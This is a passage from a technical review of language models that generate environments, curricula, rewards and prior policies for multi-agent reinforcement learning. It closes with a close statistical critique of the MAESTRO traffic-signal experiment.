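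1. A person writes a short specification with the game's name and its main rules.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the game as a single JavaScript file. A fixed prompt lists the functions that the training software needs, such as one that restarts the game with a given seed.
3. A script runs the game and checks that it returns proper observations. It then plays the same random actions in two separate copies, which must produce identical observations.
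4. Standard learners train on the game, and the researchers compare the trained agent with one that acts at random.

Running two copies exposes uncontrolled randomness, which would make experiments impossible to repeat. It does not detect a door that never opens, which stays shut in both copies. All the games passed the script on the first attempt, but Truong and colleagues still recommend that people play them, because a game can run without errors and still not follow the intended rules. Playing requires only a web browser, and one sentence of feedback is often enough for the model to correct the code.

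Training an agent in an environment can show that the environment is learnable, but a failure to learn may be due to the algorithm. Truong and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, on eight games and had 20 people play each game for 100 seconds. At least one algorithm reached the average human score in six games. Only PPO did so in a version of Flappy Bird, and only IMPALA did so in CoinRun, after 81 million steps. Testing with only one algorithm would have wrongly suggested that one of these two games was too hard to learn. Neither algorithm reached the human average in the remaining two of the eight games, although the people's scores show that higher scores were possible.

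The approach depends on fast simulation. Truong and colleagues trained a small network with IMPALA at about 1.07 million steps per second on a machine with four high-end GPUs, which makes it practical to generate many games and discard the bad ones.

*OCTAX* (Radji, Michel and Piteau, 2025) uses a language model to write games for CHIP-8, a simple game platform from the 1970s. The model writes the game's code and revises it using the compiler's error messages until it works. Software then prompts the model to write a function that reads the score and another that detects the end of the game. Finally, the model receives the finished game and a description of a harder level, and writes that level.

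Claude Opus 4.1 wrote three levels of a shooting game this way. The targets are stationary in the first, disappear after a time in the second, and both move and disappear in the third. PPO agents reached average scores of 10, 9 and 8 and learned more slowly at each successive level, so the levels did get harder. A curriculum is meant to let practice on easy levels help an agent on harder ones, but the experiment did not test this.

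The functions that read the score and detect the end of the game need careful checking. Radji and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to work them out from the code of 21 existing games. Its version of the score matched the hand-written one in 57 per cent of the games, and its rule for the end of the game matched in only 19 per cent. It often missed one of several conditions that end a game. An agent trained with such an error might keep collecting experience after it has lost. The task should be easier when the model wrote the game, including the code that stores the score, but Radji and colleagues still conclude that people must supervise this step.

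A cooperative environment would need a check that the task requires more than one agent, which neither system includes. A generated kitchen could pass every test described here even if one cook can do all the work. Training the team once normally and once with one agent standing still would reveal the problem, because the score should be much lower in the second run if the task requires both agents. Radji and colleagues plan to support multi-player games, where this check would be useful.

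### Unsolvable tasks, drift and forgetting

A model asked for harder tasks may produce impossible ones. In Yeo and colleagues' formal description of this risk, the generator looks for the environment in which the current agent scores lowest, provided the task remains solvable. Without that condition, the best answer would be a room where the robot cannot reach its goal.

In a prototype by Yeo and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini is given a map of a robot's route to a refrigerator and moves the furniture to make the route harder, for example by narrowing a passage. Software slides each object towards its new position and stops it before it hits anything. This keeps objects from overlapping, but a sofa can still block a doorway without touching another object, so it is also necessary to check that a route still exists. The model also has trouble predicting how a move will change the room, so the researchers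 tried showing it the new map and letting it revise the move. They have not yet trained an agent in the altered rooms.

Tasks can also be too easy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Trainee to Trainer* that very easy environments stop improving a policy early, while very hard ones provide almost no learning signal. In their experiments, a model adjusts a generator of puzzles in which several agents must cross a grid without colliding. With three agents, this produced valid solutions 51.7 per cent of the time, compared with 40.4 per cent after training on a randomly chosen configuration. However, the trained policy is a language model that plans every agent's path, so the language model is still needed after training. The result supports adjusting tasks to observed failures, but it may not carry over to small policies that control one agent each.

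A curriculum can also drift away from the conditions in which the team will work. The aim is a high average return over those conditions, but a designer that keeps targeting the team's weaknesses may train it mostly on situations that rarely occur. In cMALC-D, the limits allow cars 1 metre long and 5 metres wide, and a usual acceleration greater than the maximum. The test contexts were also random, so a good score shows that the signals cope with unusual vehicles, but they may not control Hangzhou's real traffic well. CRAFT reduces drift by requiring the last stage to match the final goal. cMALC-D could similarly end training on recorded traffic and be tested on recordings from other days.

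Forgetting is harder to detect because a team's score on the current task can rise while it loses older skills. The falling test rewards of cMALC-D without blending might be an example, though Satheesh and colleagues attribute them to the model proposing too narrow a range of contexts. Testing the team on all its earlier contexts after each stage would distinguish the two explanations, since only forgetting would lower its score on contexts it had already mastered.

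To guard against forgetting, CRAFT uses a prompt that encourages the model to keep rewarding earlier skills in later stages, and requires the image model to report whether the robots have lost any of them. Pantè and colleagues retested their teams on maps from the curriculum, after giving each team another 10 million steps of practice on the map. VIP's team won every battle between three stalkers and three zealots, compared with 42 per cent for the team trained on random tasks. Because of the extra practice, the test measures relearning as much as memory.

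The most direct protection against forgetting is to keep practising old tasks. PLR does this by design, and blending does it partly, because half of each blended context comes from the past. Practising old tasks takes training time away from new ones, so a designer should compare it with training for longer on the conditions the team will face.

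## Prior policies and planning functions written by the model

Rewards and curricula leave the agents to discover how to act. A language model can also specify how to act by writing a short program that maps an agent's observations to an action. Such programs are often too crude to deploy. For example, a rule for carrying onions might ignore the other cook in the corridor. But these programs can still guide training as prior policies whose influence fades.

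### How a prior pulls on the learner

An actor-critic learner such as MADDPG adjusts each policy, or actor, to minimise a loss L_RL, which falls as the critic's estimate of the return rises. A prior adds a penalty:

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + α(t) · D(π_θ, π_prior)

Here θ stands for the actor's parameters, D measures how far the actor departs from the prior, and α(t) is the weight of the penalty at time t. For continuous actions, D is usually the squared distance between the actor's action and the prior's. Wu's MAESTRO uses such a penalty, with a weight that falls linearly from 0.5 to 0 over 200 episodes.

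Suppose a robot must choose a speed a. The prior recommends 0.2, while the critic's estimate is Q(a) = −(a − 0.8)², which is highest at 0.8. The actor currently outputs 0.5. One gradient step of size 0.1 changes the speed by

0.1 × [2(0.8 − 0.5) + 2α(0.2 − 0.5)] = 0.06 − 0.06α

| Weight α | Push from the critic | Push from the prior | Speed after one step | Speed after many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
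| 2 | +0.06 | −0.12 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | +0.06 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 0 | +0.06 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The final speed is (0.8 + 0.2α) / (1 + α), a weighted average of the two recommendations. *Reinforcement Learning Your Way* (2022) describes control regularisation, an older method that directly averages the actions of the actor and the prior in this way.

If the prior is wrong and the weight stays at 2, the robot will drive at 0.4 however long it trains, because the loss is lowest there. The prior's influence also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the critic's estimates were ten times larger, the same weight would let the robot reach 0.7.

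With a sparse reward, the critic's estimates are nearly identical until the first success, so the prior drives almost all of the change in the policy. The prior is most useful at this stage because imitating it may produce that first success.

For discrete actions, D is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π_θ(a) ln(π_θ(a) / π_prior(a)). In a single decision, the optimal policy under this penalty gives each action a probability proportional to π_prior(a) · exp(Q(a)/α). Suppose the prior gives a probability of 90 per cent to fetching an onion and 10 per cent to fetching a dish, although the dish is worth 1 point more. The cook then fetches the dish 23 per cent of the time with α = 1, and 86 per cent with α = 0.25. If the prior gave the dish zero probability, the cook could never fetch it for any α above 0.

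*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (2024) adds a KL penalty to PPO, but it samples five suggested actions from a language model during training instead of having the model write a program once. The policy it trains is itself a small language model, so the deployed system is heavier than the ones described here.

A prior can have a lasting effect even after its weight reaches zero. For example, two cooks can circle a kitchen equally well in either direction, and an early preference may determine which direction they learn. The survey *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024) describes instructRL, which turned a person's instructions into a prior for the cooperative card game Hanabi. The agents learned to play well in the way the person preferred, even when the prior was imperfect. Adding the prior to agents that had already finished training brought no meaningful improvement.

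### Learning from a prior that is partly wrong

Two single-agent studies show that learners can respond differently to a flawed program. *RLingua* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to write rule-based controllers for a robot arm. The controller contributes a penalty like the one above and supplies some of the actions during training, with a probability that decays. On 12 tasks with sparse rewards, the guided learner succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, while the same learner without guidance failed completely on ten of them.

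Results were worse for stacking cubes. GPT-4's controller succeeded 44 per cent of the time on its own, but the policy trained with its help almost always failed. Chen and colleagues suspect that the task was too long, and suggest splitting it into two simpler tasks that their method can learn perfectly. They could tell that training had lowered the success rate only because they had also tested the controller alone.

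Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, started with a working program that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had written for an agent that must fetch a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a box. They deliberately replaced one or two of the program's eight skills with random actions, then used the damaged program to prepare a learner in two ways.

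A learner trained on the program's successful episodes began by copying the program's actions. Its return started high and collapsed to almost zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps. With one damaged skill, it recovered to only about 0.4 to 0.7 by 2 million steps. Other learners learned only how promising each situation was and gave every action in it the same starting value, Q(o, a) = V(o). These learners did not collapse, and with one damaged skill most reached a return of about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. A learner with no help stayed near zero.

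The type of mistake also mattered. Damaging the skill of picking up the key left the program's own return at about 0.88, because an agent acting randomly next to the key soon picks it up by chance. Damaging the search for the box cut the return to about 0.2 and slowed learning the most.

The two methods also differed in how they calculated values and in whether they kept failed episodes, so copying actions may not be the only cause of the collapse. In a team, a bad prior could do further damage because teammates would adapt to the behaviour it produces.

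### LAMARL: robots that assemble into shapes

*LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write both a prior policy and a reward for a team. In its task, 30 identical simulated robots must spread out evenly inside a target region, such as the shape of a letter, without colliding. The robots have no assigned places, and each senses only what is within 0.4 metres.

The prompt describes the task, includes questions to guide the model's reasoning, and lists ready-made functions that the generated code can call. The model then works in four steps.

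1. It identifies the constraints: enter the region, avoid collisions, move in step with neighbours and explore unoccupied cells.
2. It classes the first three as basic and exploration as complex.
3. It writes a prior policy for the basic constraints, and a reward for the three it considers essential to success: entering, avoiding collisions and exploring.
4. It checks both functions against its own analysis and asks the user for changes if something is missing.

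The prior adds up three forces that attract a robot to the region, repel it from its neighbours, and match its motion to theirs. None of these forces sends robots towards empty cells, so they have to learn this from the reward. The reward is 1 when a robot is inside the region, clear of its neighbours and finished exploring, and 0 otherwise.

The learner is MADDPG. The critic trains on the reward, and the actor trains to maximise

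Q − α(a − a_prior)²

Only this update uses the prior, so the finished robots run just the trained network. Zhu and colleagues do not give the value of α or say whether it falls during training. If α stays constant, the trained policy is still pulled towards a rule that ignores empty cells. The researchers also changed the critic to receive only one robot's observation and action. This makes large teams practical but removes the team-wide information that MADDPG's critic normally uses.

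The table compares LAMARL with three alternatives. Coverage is the share of the region's cells that robots occupy, averaged over 26 letters. Unevenness measures how much the area around each robot varies, so lower is better.

| Method | Coverage | Unevenness, "R" | Unevenness, "L" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMARL | 0.584 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Mean-shift, a controller designed by experts | 0.582 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
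| MADDPG with a hand-written reward | 0.563 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| MADDPG with a reward inferred from expert data | 0.541 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

LAMARL roughly matched the expert controller, which is impressive for generated code. Its lead over the baseline with a hand-written reward may come entirely from the prior, which that baseline lacked. The experiments also do not test the prior on its own, so they do not show how much training added to it.

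All four methods also ran on eight real robots. LAMARL formed every shape without collisions, and the expert controller did almost as well, though its "B" was slightly uneven. The other two methods had trouble with complex shapes such as "R" and "T". The researchers judged these results by eye and published no measurements.

### What LAMARL's percentages measure

According to the paper's abstract, the prior improves sample efficiency by an average of 185.9 per cent. This figure is the number of training episodes needed without the prior divided by the number needed with it. On average, training was therefore about 1.86 times as fast, not 2.86 times as the percentage would normally imply, and needed about 46 per cent fewer episodes. For the letter "R", for example, unevenness levelled off after 1,360 episodes without the prior and 720 with it, and 1,360 / 720 is 188.9 per cent.

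The ratio does not measure differences in quality. On "R", unevenness levelled off at 0.11 with the prior and 0.15 without it. On "L" and "T", robots trained without the prior still collided after 4,000 episodes. However, Zhu and colleagues do not report repeating the training with different seeds, so the size of the average gain is uncertain.

The other headline figure, an improvement of 28.5 to 67.5 per cent from structured prompts, refers to the language model's answers, not the robots' performance. The researchers asked OpenAI's o1-preview for the two functions 200 times with each version of the prompt and counted an answer as a success if its logic matched the functions they had used for training.

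| Prompt | Successful answers | Difference from full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 68.5% | |
| Without the guiding questions | 40.0% | 28.5 points |
| Without the ready-made functions | 2.5% | 66.0 points |
| Without either | 1.0% | 67.5 points |

The improvements are therefore in percentage points. People had to write the ready-made functions, and almost nothing worked without them, so the paper goes too far in calling the process fully autonomous. Even the full prompt failed almost one time in three, so the final check is essential.

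### YOLO-MARL: a planner that pays for following the plan

LAMARL's prior specifies a force for every robot at every moment. In *YOLO-MARL*, Zhuang, Shen and colleagues (2024) ask the language model only for a plan that divides the work. Their single exchange with the model takes place before training and has three stages.

1. **Strategy generation.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads a description of the environment and its rules, then writes a strategy in words.
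2. **State interpretation.** The researchers supply a function that turns the simulator's unlabelled numbers into named quantities, such as the positions of agents and food.
3. **Planning function.** The model receives the strategy and the interpretation code, and writes a Python function that assigns each agent a task at every step.

In Level-Based Foraging, the tasks include going to a particular food item and picking it up. Software then works out which actions fit the task. If the food lies to the north-east, moving either north or east counts. Agent i earns a bonus Δrᵢ = r′ if its action fits and a penalty Δrᵢ = p′ if it doesn't, and the whole team trains on

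R = r + Σᵢ Δrᵢ

where r is the task reward. Suppose r′ is 0.1 and p′ is −0.1, and one agent follows the plan while its partner wanders off. The two amounts cancel, and both agents receive nothing extra. The planning function contains the information needed to tell the agents apart, but adding up their payments discards it.

YOLO-MARL's published algorithm rewards agents throughout training for agreeing with the planner's policy, so the planner is closer to a reward program than to a prior whose influence fades. After training, the agents use neither the planner nor the language model, and the evaluation counts only the task reward.

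The table shows the average return over three seeds in a foraging task with two agents and two food items. In each pair, the left figure is for the learner alone and the right figure is for YOLO-MARL.

| Learner | After 200,000 steps | After 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.38 → 0.78 |
| MADDPG | 0.09 → 0.13 | 0.32 → 0.44 |
| MAPPO | 0.31 → 0.93 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

The paper's headline gain of 105 per cent is for QMIX. MAPPO learned much faster with the planner but reached the same final level as without it, and MAPPO alone beat QMIX with the planner. Someone already using QMIX here would therefore have gained more by switching to MAPPO than by adding a language model. QMIX averaged 0.95 across three separately generated planning functions, compared with 0.36 alone, so the gains did not depend on one lucky program.

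Gains were smaller in Simple Spread, where the reward is less sparse. With three agents, the return improved by 7.7 per cent for QMIX and 8.8 per cent for MADDPG. With four, it improved by 2.4 per cent for QMIX and 18.1 per cent for MADDPG. Zhuang and colleagues did not test MAPPO there.

They also had the model write a reward function instead of a planner. Agents trained on it did worse than agents trained on the ordinary reward, and with MAPPO the return stayed near zero through four rounds of revision. This is weak evidence against reward programs in general, because the test used the generated reward alone, whereas most of the methods described earlier add a generated reward to the task reward and compare several candidates per round.

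*LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems* (2025) has language models guide the agents periodically instead of in a single exchange. In a simulation of aircraft fighting wildfires, this worked better than rule-based guidance or no guidance.

### Constraining behaviour or changing the objective

A prior recommends actions, whereas a reward program evaluates what the agents do. Once a prior's weight reaches zero, the learner optimises the same objective as it would have without the prior. A reward program can change which policy is best for as long as it remains, unless it is potential-based. A prior that never fades also changes the objective, because a KL penalty with a constant weight α has the same effect as subtracting α ln(π_θ(a) / π_prior(a)) from the reward at every step.

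Mistakes in a prior policy usually take less work to find than mistakes in a reward program. An engineer can run the prior in the simulator before any training and see a robot turning in circles, while a bad reward program may look sensible until a team has trained with it. A prior also gives agents no reward that they could collect by repeating a useless action.

A good prior policy is harder to write than a good reward function, because recognising progress is easier than specifying how to achieve it. In LAMARL, for example, the language model could reward exploring empty cells but left exploration out of the prior policy.

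Another difficulty is that agents may be unable to imitate a prior that uses information hidden from them. Both kinds of program can read the simulator's full state, since neither runs after training. Suppose a key lies to the left or the right, out of the agent's sight, and the prior always heads towards it. The squared penalty pulls the agent towards the average of the two directions, which is straight ahead, so it never reaches the key. Kadkol and Wong allowed for this by training an imitator on the agent's observations and estimating the value of each situation from the imitator's results.

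Priors are also easier than rewards to adjust during training. Revising a reward leaves outdated values in the learner's stored experience, a problem that *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns about. A prior's weight can be changed without causing this problem because the software recalculates the penalty at each update.

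### Programs that replace the learner

If a generated program is good enough, the team may not need to learn. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) has a language model write complete policies for multi-player games and improve on the three best programs so far. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), all the agents run copies of one Python program, which a language model revises based on how the copies performed together.

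In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) go furthest. They give a simulator's source code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs GPT-6 Astra and writes, tests and revises a policy without human help. The benchmarks include the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and the family of simple environments that contains Simple Spread. They report that the programs matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning with far less simulated experience, and that some worked without any trial runs. Although no training takes place, this still counts as training-time design because the finished programs make no model calls.

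Their measure of efficiency counts simulated steps but not the computation used for the model's reasoning. As in *GARDEN*'s tests, the model's training text may have included these public benchmarks.

Even so, the result weakens one argument for LAMARL, which combined generated code with learning because language models in early 2025 could not reliably write complete controllers for complex teams. A designer with a current model should first test the generated program on its own. If the program does not perform well enough, it can still serve as the prior, and its score is the baseline the trained team should beat.

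## Curriculum, reward and prior combined: the MAESTRO traffic-signal experiment

Most of the methods described so far change one or two parts of training. Wu's MAESTRO, introduced in November 2025, changes three: the training traffic, the reward and the prior policy that guides the signals. The paper claims better and more consistent control, and gives enough detail for readers to check much of this claim.

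### Sixteen signals and three configurations

MAESTRO trains its 16 Hangzhou signals in CityFlow, a traffic simulator. Each agent observes its junction's queues, the vehicles flowing in and out, how full the roads are, the current phase, how long that phase has lasted and a short history. It then chooses one of the four phases. MADDPG trains the agents for 200 episodes of 360 steps, or 72,000 steps in all. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, runs in an outer loop around MADDPG.

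1. Software sets a difficulty d from the team's recent returns.
2. The model receives d and some statistics and describes a traffic situation in words, which software turns into simulator settings.
3. The agents control the signals for one episode, and software stores their experience.
4. In the full system, the model supplies new parameters for the reward and the prior when certain conditions hold.
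5. MADDPG updates the policies from the stored experience.

Wu compares three configurations, with A2 as the baseline.

| Configuration | Prompt for the curriculum | Reward | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | structured, with limits on the settings | the environment's own | none |
| A7, the full system | same as A2 | the environment's own plus one set by the model | yes |
| A8 | looser, allowing more varied traffic | the environment's own | none |

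### The difficulty rule

Difficulty starts at 0.3 and can rise to 1.0. After each episode, software compares the average of the last five returns with 165, which according to Wu is the average return of a competent fixed-time controller (one that switches phases on a preset timetable).

| Condition | Change in d |
|---|---|
| Average of at least 173.25 (1.05 × 165) twice in a row | +0.05 |
| Average below 156.75 (0.95 × 165) once | −0.10 |
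| No change in d for 15 episodes | +0.05 |
| None of these | none |

A team whose averages stay between the two limits still gets harder traffic, because d rises every 15 episodes. It can rise 13 times in 200 episodes, which is enough to take it from 0.3 to 0.95. A single average below 156.75 undoes two of these increases.

Software converts the difficulty d into vehicle settings by linear interpolation. In an invented example where the top speed ranges from 8 to 16 metres per second, d = 0.5 gives 12 and d = 0.55 gives 12.4. The software then varies each setting at random by up to 20 per cent, so at d = 0.5 the top speed could be anywhere from 9.6 to 14.4. That range is much wider than the 0.4 change produced by one step in difficulty.

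Faster cars, quicker acceleration and smaller gaps between vehicles all count as harder, which is surprising because these changes normally help a junction clear its queue. Wu reports that queues and delays did grow with d in pilot runs under fixed-time control. This might be because the number of arriving vehicles also varies between scenarios. A higher top speed can also raise the measured delay without slowing anyone down, because traffic engineers usually define delay as travel time beyond what the same trip would take on an empty road.

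None of these steps needs a language model. The model contributes the description, which can specify patterns that a single difficulty number cannot, such as a rush hour or a local bottleneck.

### One reward calculation with two formulas

GPT-4o-mini writes the reward by filling in parameters, such as the weights on delay, queue length and phase switching, in Python templates that people have already tested. The template normalises the weights and keeps the output within bounds. Software then checks the syntax, runs the code in isolation and applies safety checks. If three attempts in a row fail, the agents train on the environment's reward alone until the next attempt.

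Suppose the model chooses weights of 0.5 for delay, 0.4 for queues and 0.1 for switching, and that one step scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 on these measures. The model-set reward is then

r_LLM = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.60

Its weight depends on difficulty:

w(d) = 0.1 + 0.4d

At d = 0.5, the weight is 0.3. This example uses an environment reward of 0.44 for the step, about the average per step in an episode that returns 157. The paper gives two formulas for combining the rewards.

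| Where in the paper | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | r_env + w · r_LLM | 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.62 |
| Section on reward shaping | (1 − w) · r_env + w · r_LLM | 0.7 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.49 |

The choice of formula changes how much the model-set reward counts relative to the environment's. With the weights Wu reports, which range from 0.18 to 0.38, a point of model-set reward counts for 18 to 38 per cent as much as a point from the environment under the first formula, and 22 to 61 per cent as much under the second. The second formula also shrinks the environment's reward as traffic gets harder, so the critic has to adjust its estimates whenever d changes.

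Another problem is that the paper applies the second formula to both A2 and A7, even though A2 has no model-set reward in the training algorithm or the description of the configurations. If A2 did receive one, comparing A2 with A7 would not test the reward.

Neither formula is potential-based, and the reward set by the language model does not fade during training, so this reward can change which policy is best. However, the returns that Wu reports and the returns that control difficulty include only the environment's reward.

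### A prior that fades over the whole run

The model also fills in a template for the prior, which scores the four phases in each situation. As in LAMARL, the actor pays a squared penalty for differing from the prior:

α(t) · ‖π_θ(s) − π_LLM(s)‖²

The weight α falls linearly from 0.5 in episode 1 to 0 in episode 200. For example, an actor might give the four phases probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while the prior gives 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The squared distance is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.14, so the penalty is 0.07 at the start of training and about 0.035 halfway through.

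The prior neither chooses actions nor sets the actor's starting weights. It should support behaviour such as a "green wave", in which successive signals turn green as a group of cars reaches them. The final results come from episodes 180 to 199, by which point α has fallen to 0.05 or less. A bad prior would therefore have little direct effect on the final policies, though it could have steered them towards poor behaviour earlier in training.

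### Returns over four seeds and traffic in one

The table shows the average return in episodes 180 to 199, with standard deviations across four seeds.

| | A2 | A7 | A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 157.04 ± 3.07 | 158.87 ± 1.20 | 160.23 ± 4.73 |
| Gain over A2 | | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Worst and best seed | 152.82, 159.63 | 157.76, 160.15 | 154.72, 166.08 |

A8, which used the model only for the curriculum, had the highest average, above the full system, A7. Wu therefore emphasises A7's consistency and its larger gains in traffic measures. A7's delay was 20 to 28 per cent lower than A2's and its throughput 6 to 9 per cent higher, but these percentages come from seed 200 alone.

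| Seed 200 | A2 | A7 | A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per episode | 1,973 | 2,090 | 2,155 |
| Average travel time | 793 s | 739 s | 708 s |
| Average delay | 472 s | 378 s | 341 s |
| Average waiting time | 502 s | 422 s | 383 s |

The three returns for this seed were about 159, 160 and 161. A8 cut delay by 28 per cent but raised the return by less than 2 per cent. Either the environment's reward depends little on delay, or the three teams faced different traffic.

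The figures suggest that traffic differed between the runs. Under the usual definition of delay, subtracting it from travel time gives the time the same trips would take on empty roads, which is 321 seconds for A2, 361 for A7 and 367 for A8. These times should be nearly equal if the roads, routes and top speeds were the same. Slower cars in the A7 and A8 runs would explain the gap, and the difficulty rule treats slower cars as easier. Different routes or a different mix of completed trips could also explain it.

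Other figures are hard to reconcile with the description of the experiment. An episode is supposed to last 360 seconds, yet the average trip takes more than 700. The average wait is also longer than the average delay, although delay normally includes waiting. If each step lasts 10 seconds, as in Li and colleagues' traffic experiments, an episode would last an hour and the travel times would be possible. Wu's estimate of 1,170 extra vehicle trips an hour with A7 would then be ten times too high, because it assumes ten episodes per hour.

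*ProcessLight* (2026), which trains a language model to control signals directly, reports average travel times of 565 and 554 seconds for a fixed-time controller on two recorded Hangzhou traffic flows. All the MAESTRO teams in the table have longer travel times, but the comparison is not fair because MAESTRO generates its own traffic. Testing the trained policies on recorded flows would have allowed a fair comparison.

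The summary on the paper's listing page reports a 4.0 per cent gain for the full system, from 156.93 to 163.26. The average in the results is 158.87, a gain of about 1.2 per cent, so the summary's figure is more than three times as large.

### What the three configurations can separate

All three configurations use a curriculum written by the model, so the experiment cannot show whether this is better than a curriculum made without one. Wu nevertheless calls the curriculum the primary driver of performance. The evidence is A8's lead over A2, but those configurations compare two prompts for the same model. A useful control would keep the difficulty rule, the interpolation and the random variation but omit the model's descriptions. Satheesh and colleagues included curricula made without a language model in their traffic experiments.

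A7 adds both the model-set reward and the prior, so any difference from A2 could come from either. One might have helped while the other did harm. The experiment also has no version with template weights set by hand. Because the templates already encode what people know about good traffic control, sensible fixed weights might have worked as well as the model's. In the LLM-ALSO experiments by Wu and colleagues, fixed shaping often came close to the reward that a single model chose.

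### Late returns measured at different difficulties

The final returns come from training episodes, and each run had its own difficulty d at that point. A higher return may therefore reflect a better team or easier traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that a team's return equals its skill minus 40d. A team with skill 180 at d = 0.5 and a team with skill 172 at d = 0.3 would both score 160, although the first would score 8 points higher than the second in the same traffic.

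The rule makes this problem worse. When returns fall below 156.75, it makes the traffic easier, which tends to raise them again, so similar returns across seeds can be partly a product of the rule. A2's average of 157.04 is just above that limit, and its worst seed averaged 152.82, well below it. That seed's difficulty should have fallen repeatedly near the end of training, unless it was already at the minimum. A7's small spread would be better evidence of reliable training if its teams had also ended at similar difficulties.

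No seed's late average reached 173.25, the threshold for raising the difficulty d in response to good performance. Individual five-episode averages might have reached it, but most late increases in d probably came from the rule that raises it after 15 episodes without a change. Late in training, the curriculum therefore probably depended more on elapsed time than on the team's success.

All three averages are also below 165, the return reported for the fixed-time controller, and only one of the twelve runs exceeded it. If these figures are comparable, the trained signals performed worse than the fixed-time controller. Wu does not state the difficulty at which the controller earned 165, so it may have faced easier traffic. The short training may also explain the low returns, since 72,000 steps is very little for 16 agents. Running the controller and the trained teams on the same episodes would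 show which performs better.

### Significance tests on four runs

Wu compares the configurations with the Mann–Whitney U test, which counts how often a run from one configuration has a higher return than a run from another. Four runs per configuration give 16 pairs, and a tie counts as half. U is the smaller of the two configurations' totals, so it is near 8 when they perform equally and 0 when one has the higher return in every pair. The published U values differ from those recalculated from each seed's returns.

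| Comparison | Published U | Published p | Recalculated U | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 and A7 | 1.0 | 0.476 | 4.5 | 0.40 |
| A2 and A8 | 2.0 | 0.343 | 5 | 0.49 |
| A7 and A8 | 0.5 | 0.381 | 6 | 0.69 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the configurations were really equal, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The published values of U and p are inconsistent. With four runs on each side, a U of 1.0 would give a p-value of 0.057, not 0.476. One version of the appendix lists only two finished runs for A7, with the other two stopped at episode 16, so some of the numbers may date from before the experiment was complete. Wu acknowledges that none of the differences in return is statistically significant, and p-values recalculated from the published U values lead to the same conclusion.

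The planned test could not have found a significant difference between two configurations. Even if every run of one had beaten every run of the other, the p-value would have been 2/70, or 0.029. Wu applies a Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/3, or 0.017.

Wu argues that the differences matter in practice because the effect sizes are large. The gap between A2 and A7 is about 0.8 standard deviations. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) advises that with fewer than five runs per method, t-tests reliably detect only gaps of more than two standard deviations. It recommends about 20 runs per method for a gap of one standard deviation. By the standard formula, a gap of 0.8 requires about 26, more than twice the 12 that Wu's power analysis suggests.

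### Is the full system more consistent?

The claim about consistency deserves a separate test, because a method that rarely fails can be worth more than one with a slightly higher average. The abstract credits A7 with 2.6 times lower variance than A2. That number is actually the ratio of the standard deviations, each divided by its average. The ratio of the variances is larger:

(3.07 / 1.20)² ≈ 6.5

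However, variance estimates from four runs are very imprecise. For a difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level, a two-sided F-test requires a variance ratio of about 15.4. If the two configurations were equally variable, with normally distributed returns, a ratio of 6.5 or more in either direction would occur about one time in six. Also assuming normality, A7's true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.5.

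The ratio between A8 and A7 is 15.5, which just passes the test but would fail after a correction for three comparisons, since that raises the threshold to about 33. A7 and A8 also differ in curriculum prompt, reward and prior, so even a real difference in consistency would not show which of these caused it.

A single A2 run, which averaged 152.82, accounts for most of the contrast between A2 and A7. A2's other three runs average 158.45 with a standard deviation of about 1.5, close to A7's figures. The low run should still count, since a reliable method must avoid bad runs. But if A7 also had a one-in-four chance of such a run on each seed, four seeds would include none about 32 per cent of the time.

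Wu also reports a "Sharpe ratio", borrowed from finance:

(average return − A2's average) / standard deviation

The measure is (158.87 − 157.04) / 1.20 = 1.53 for A7 and 0.67 for A8. It provides no independent support, because it depends on the same uncertain small gain and standard deviation. The fact that A7's worst seed beat A2's average provides no independent support either. One version of the appendix describes A7 as having "zero deployment risk" based on two finished runs, which are too few to justify the claim.

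### Old rewards in the learner's memory

Another possible weakness of A7 is that MADDPG, like QMIX in the LLM-ALSO experiments, may train on outdated rewards after a revision. MAESTRO's algorithm stores the combined reward for each step, and the weight w also changes with difficulty, so a training batch can mix rewards calculated in many different ways. The other two configurations avoid this weakness.

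*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested how much harm this can do. A small language model set five weights in a potential-based reward, and QMIX trained teams of three agents with five seeds. The table gives success rates or win rates in per cent.

| Shaping weights | Simple Spread | Level-Based Foraging | StarCraft, 3 marines |
|---|---|---|---|
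| No shaping | 74.4 | 0.1 | 98.8 |
| New weights every episode | 15.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 |
| Weights fixed within each phase | 84.1 | above 94 | 99.8 |
| Weights smoothed over time | 86.7 | 95.9 | 99.9 |

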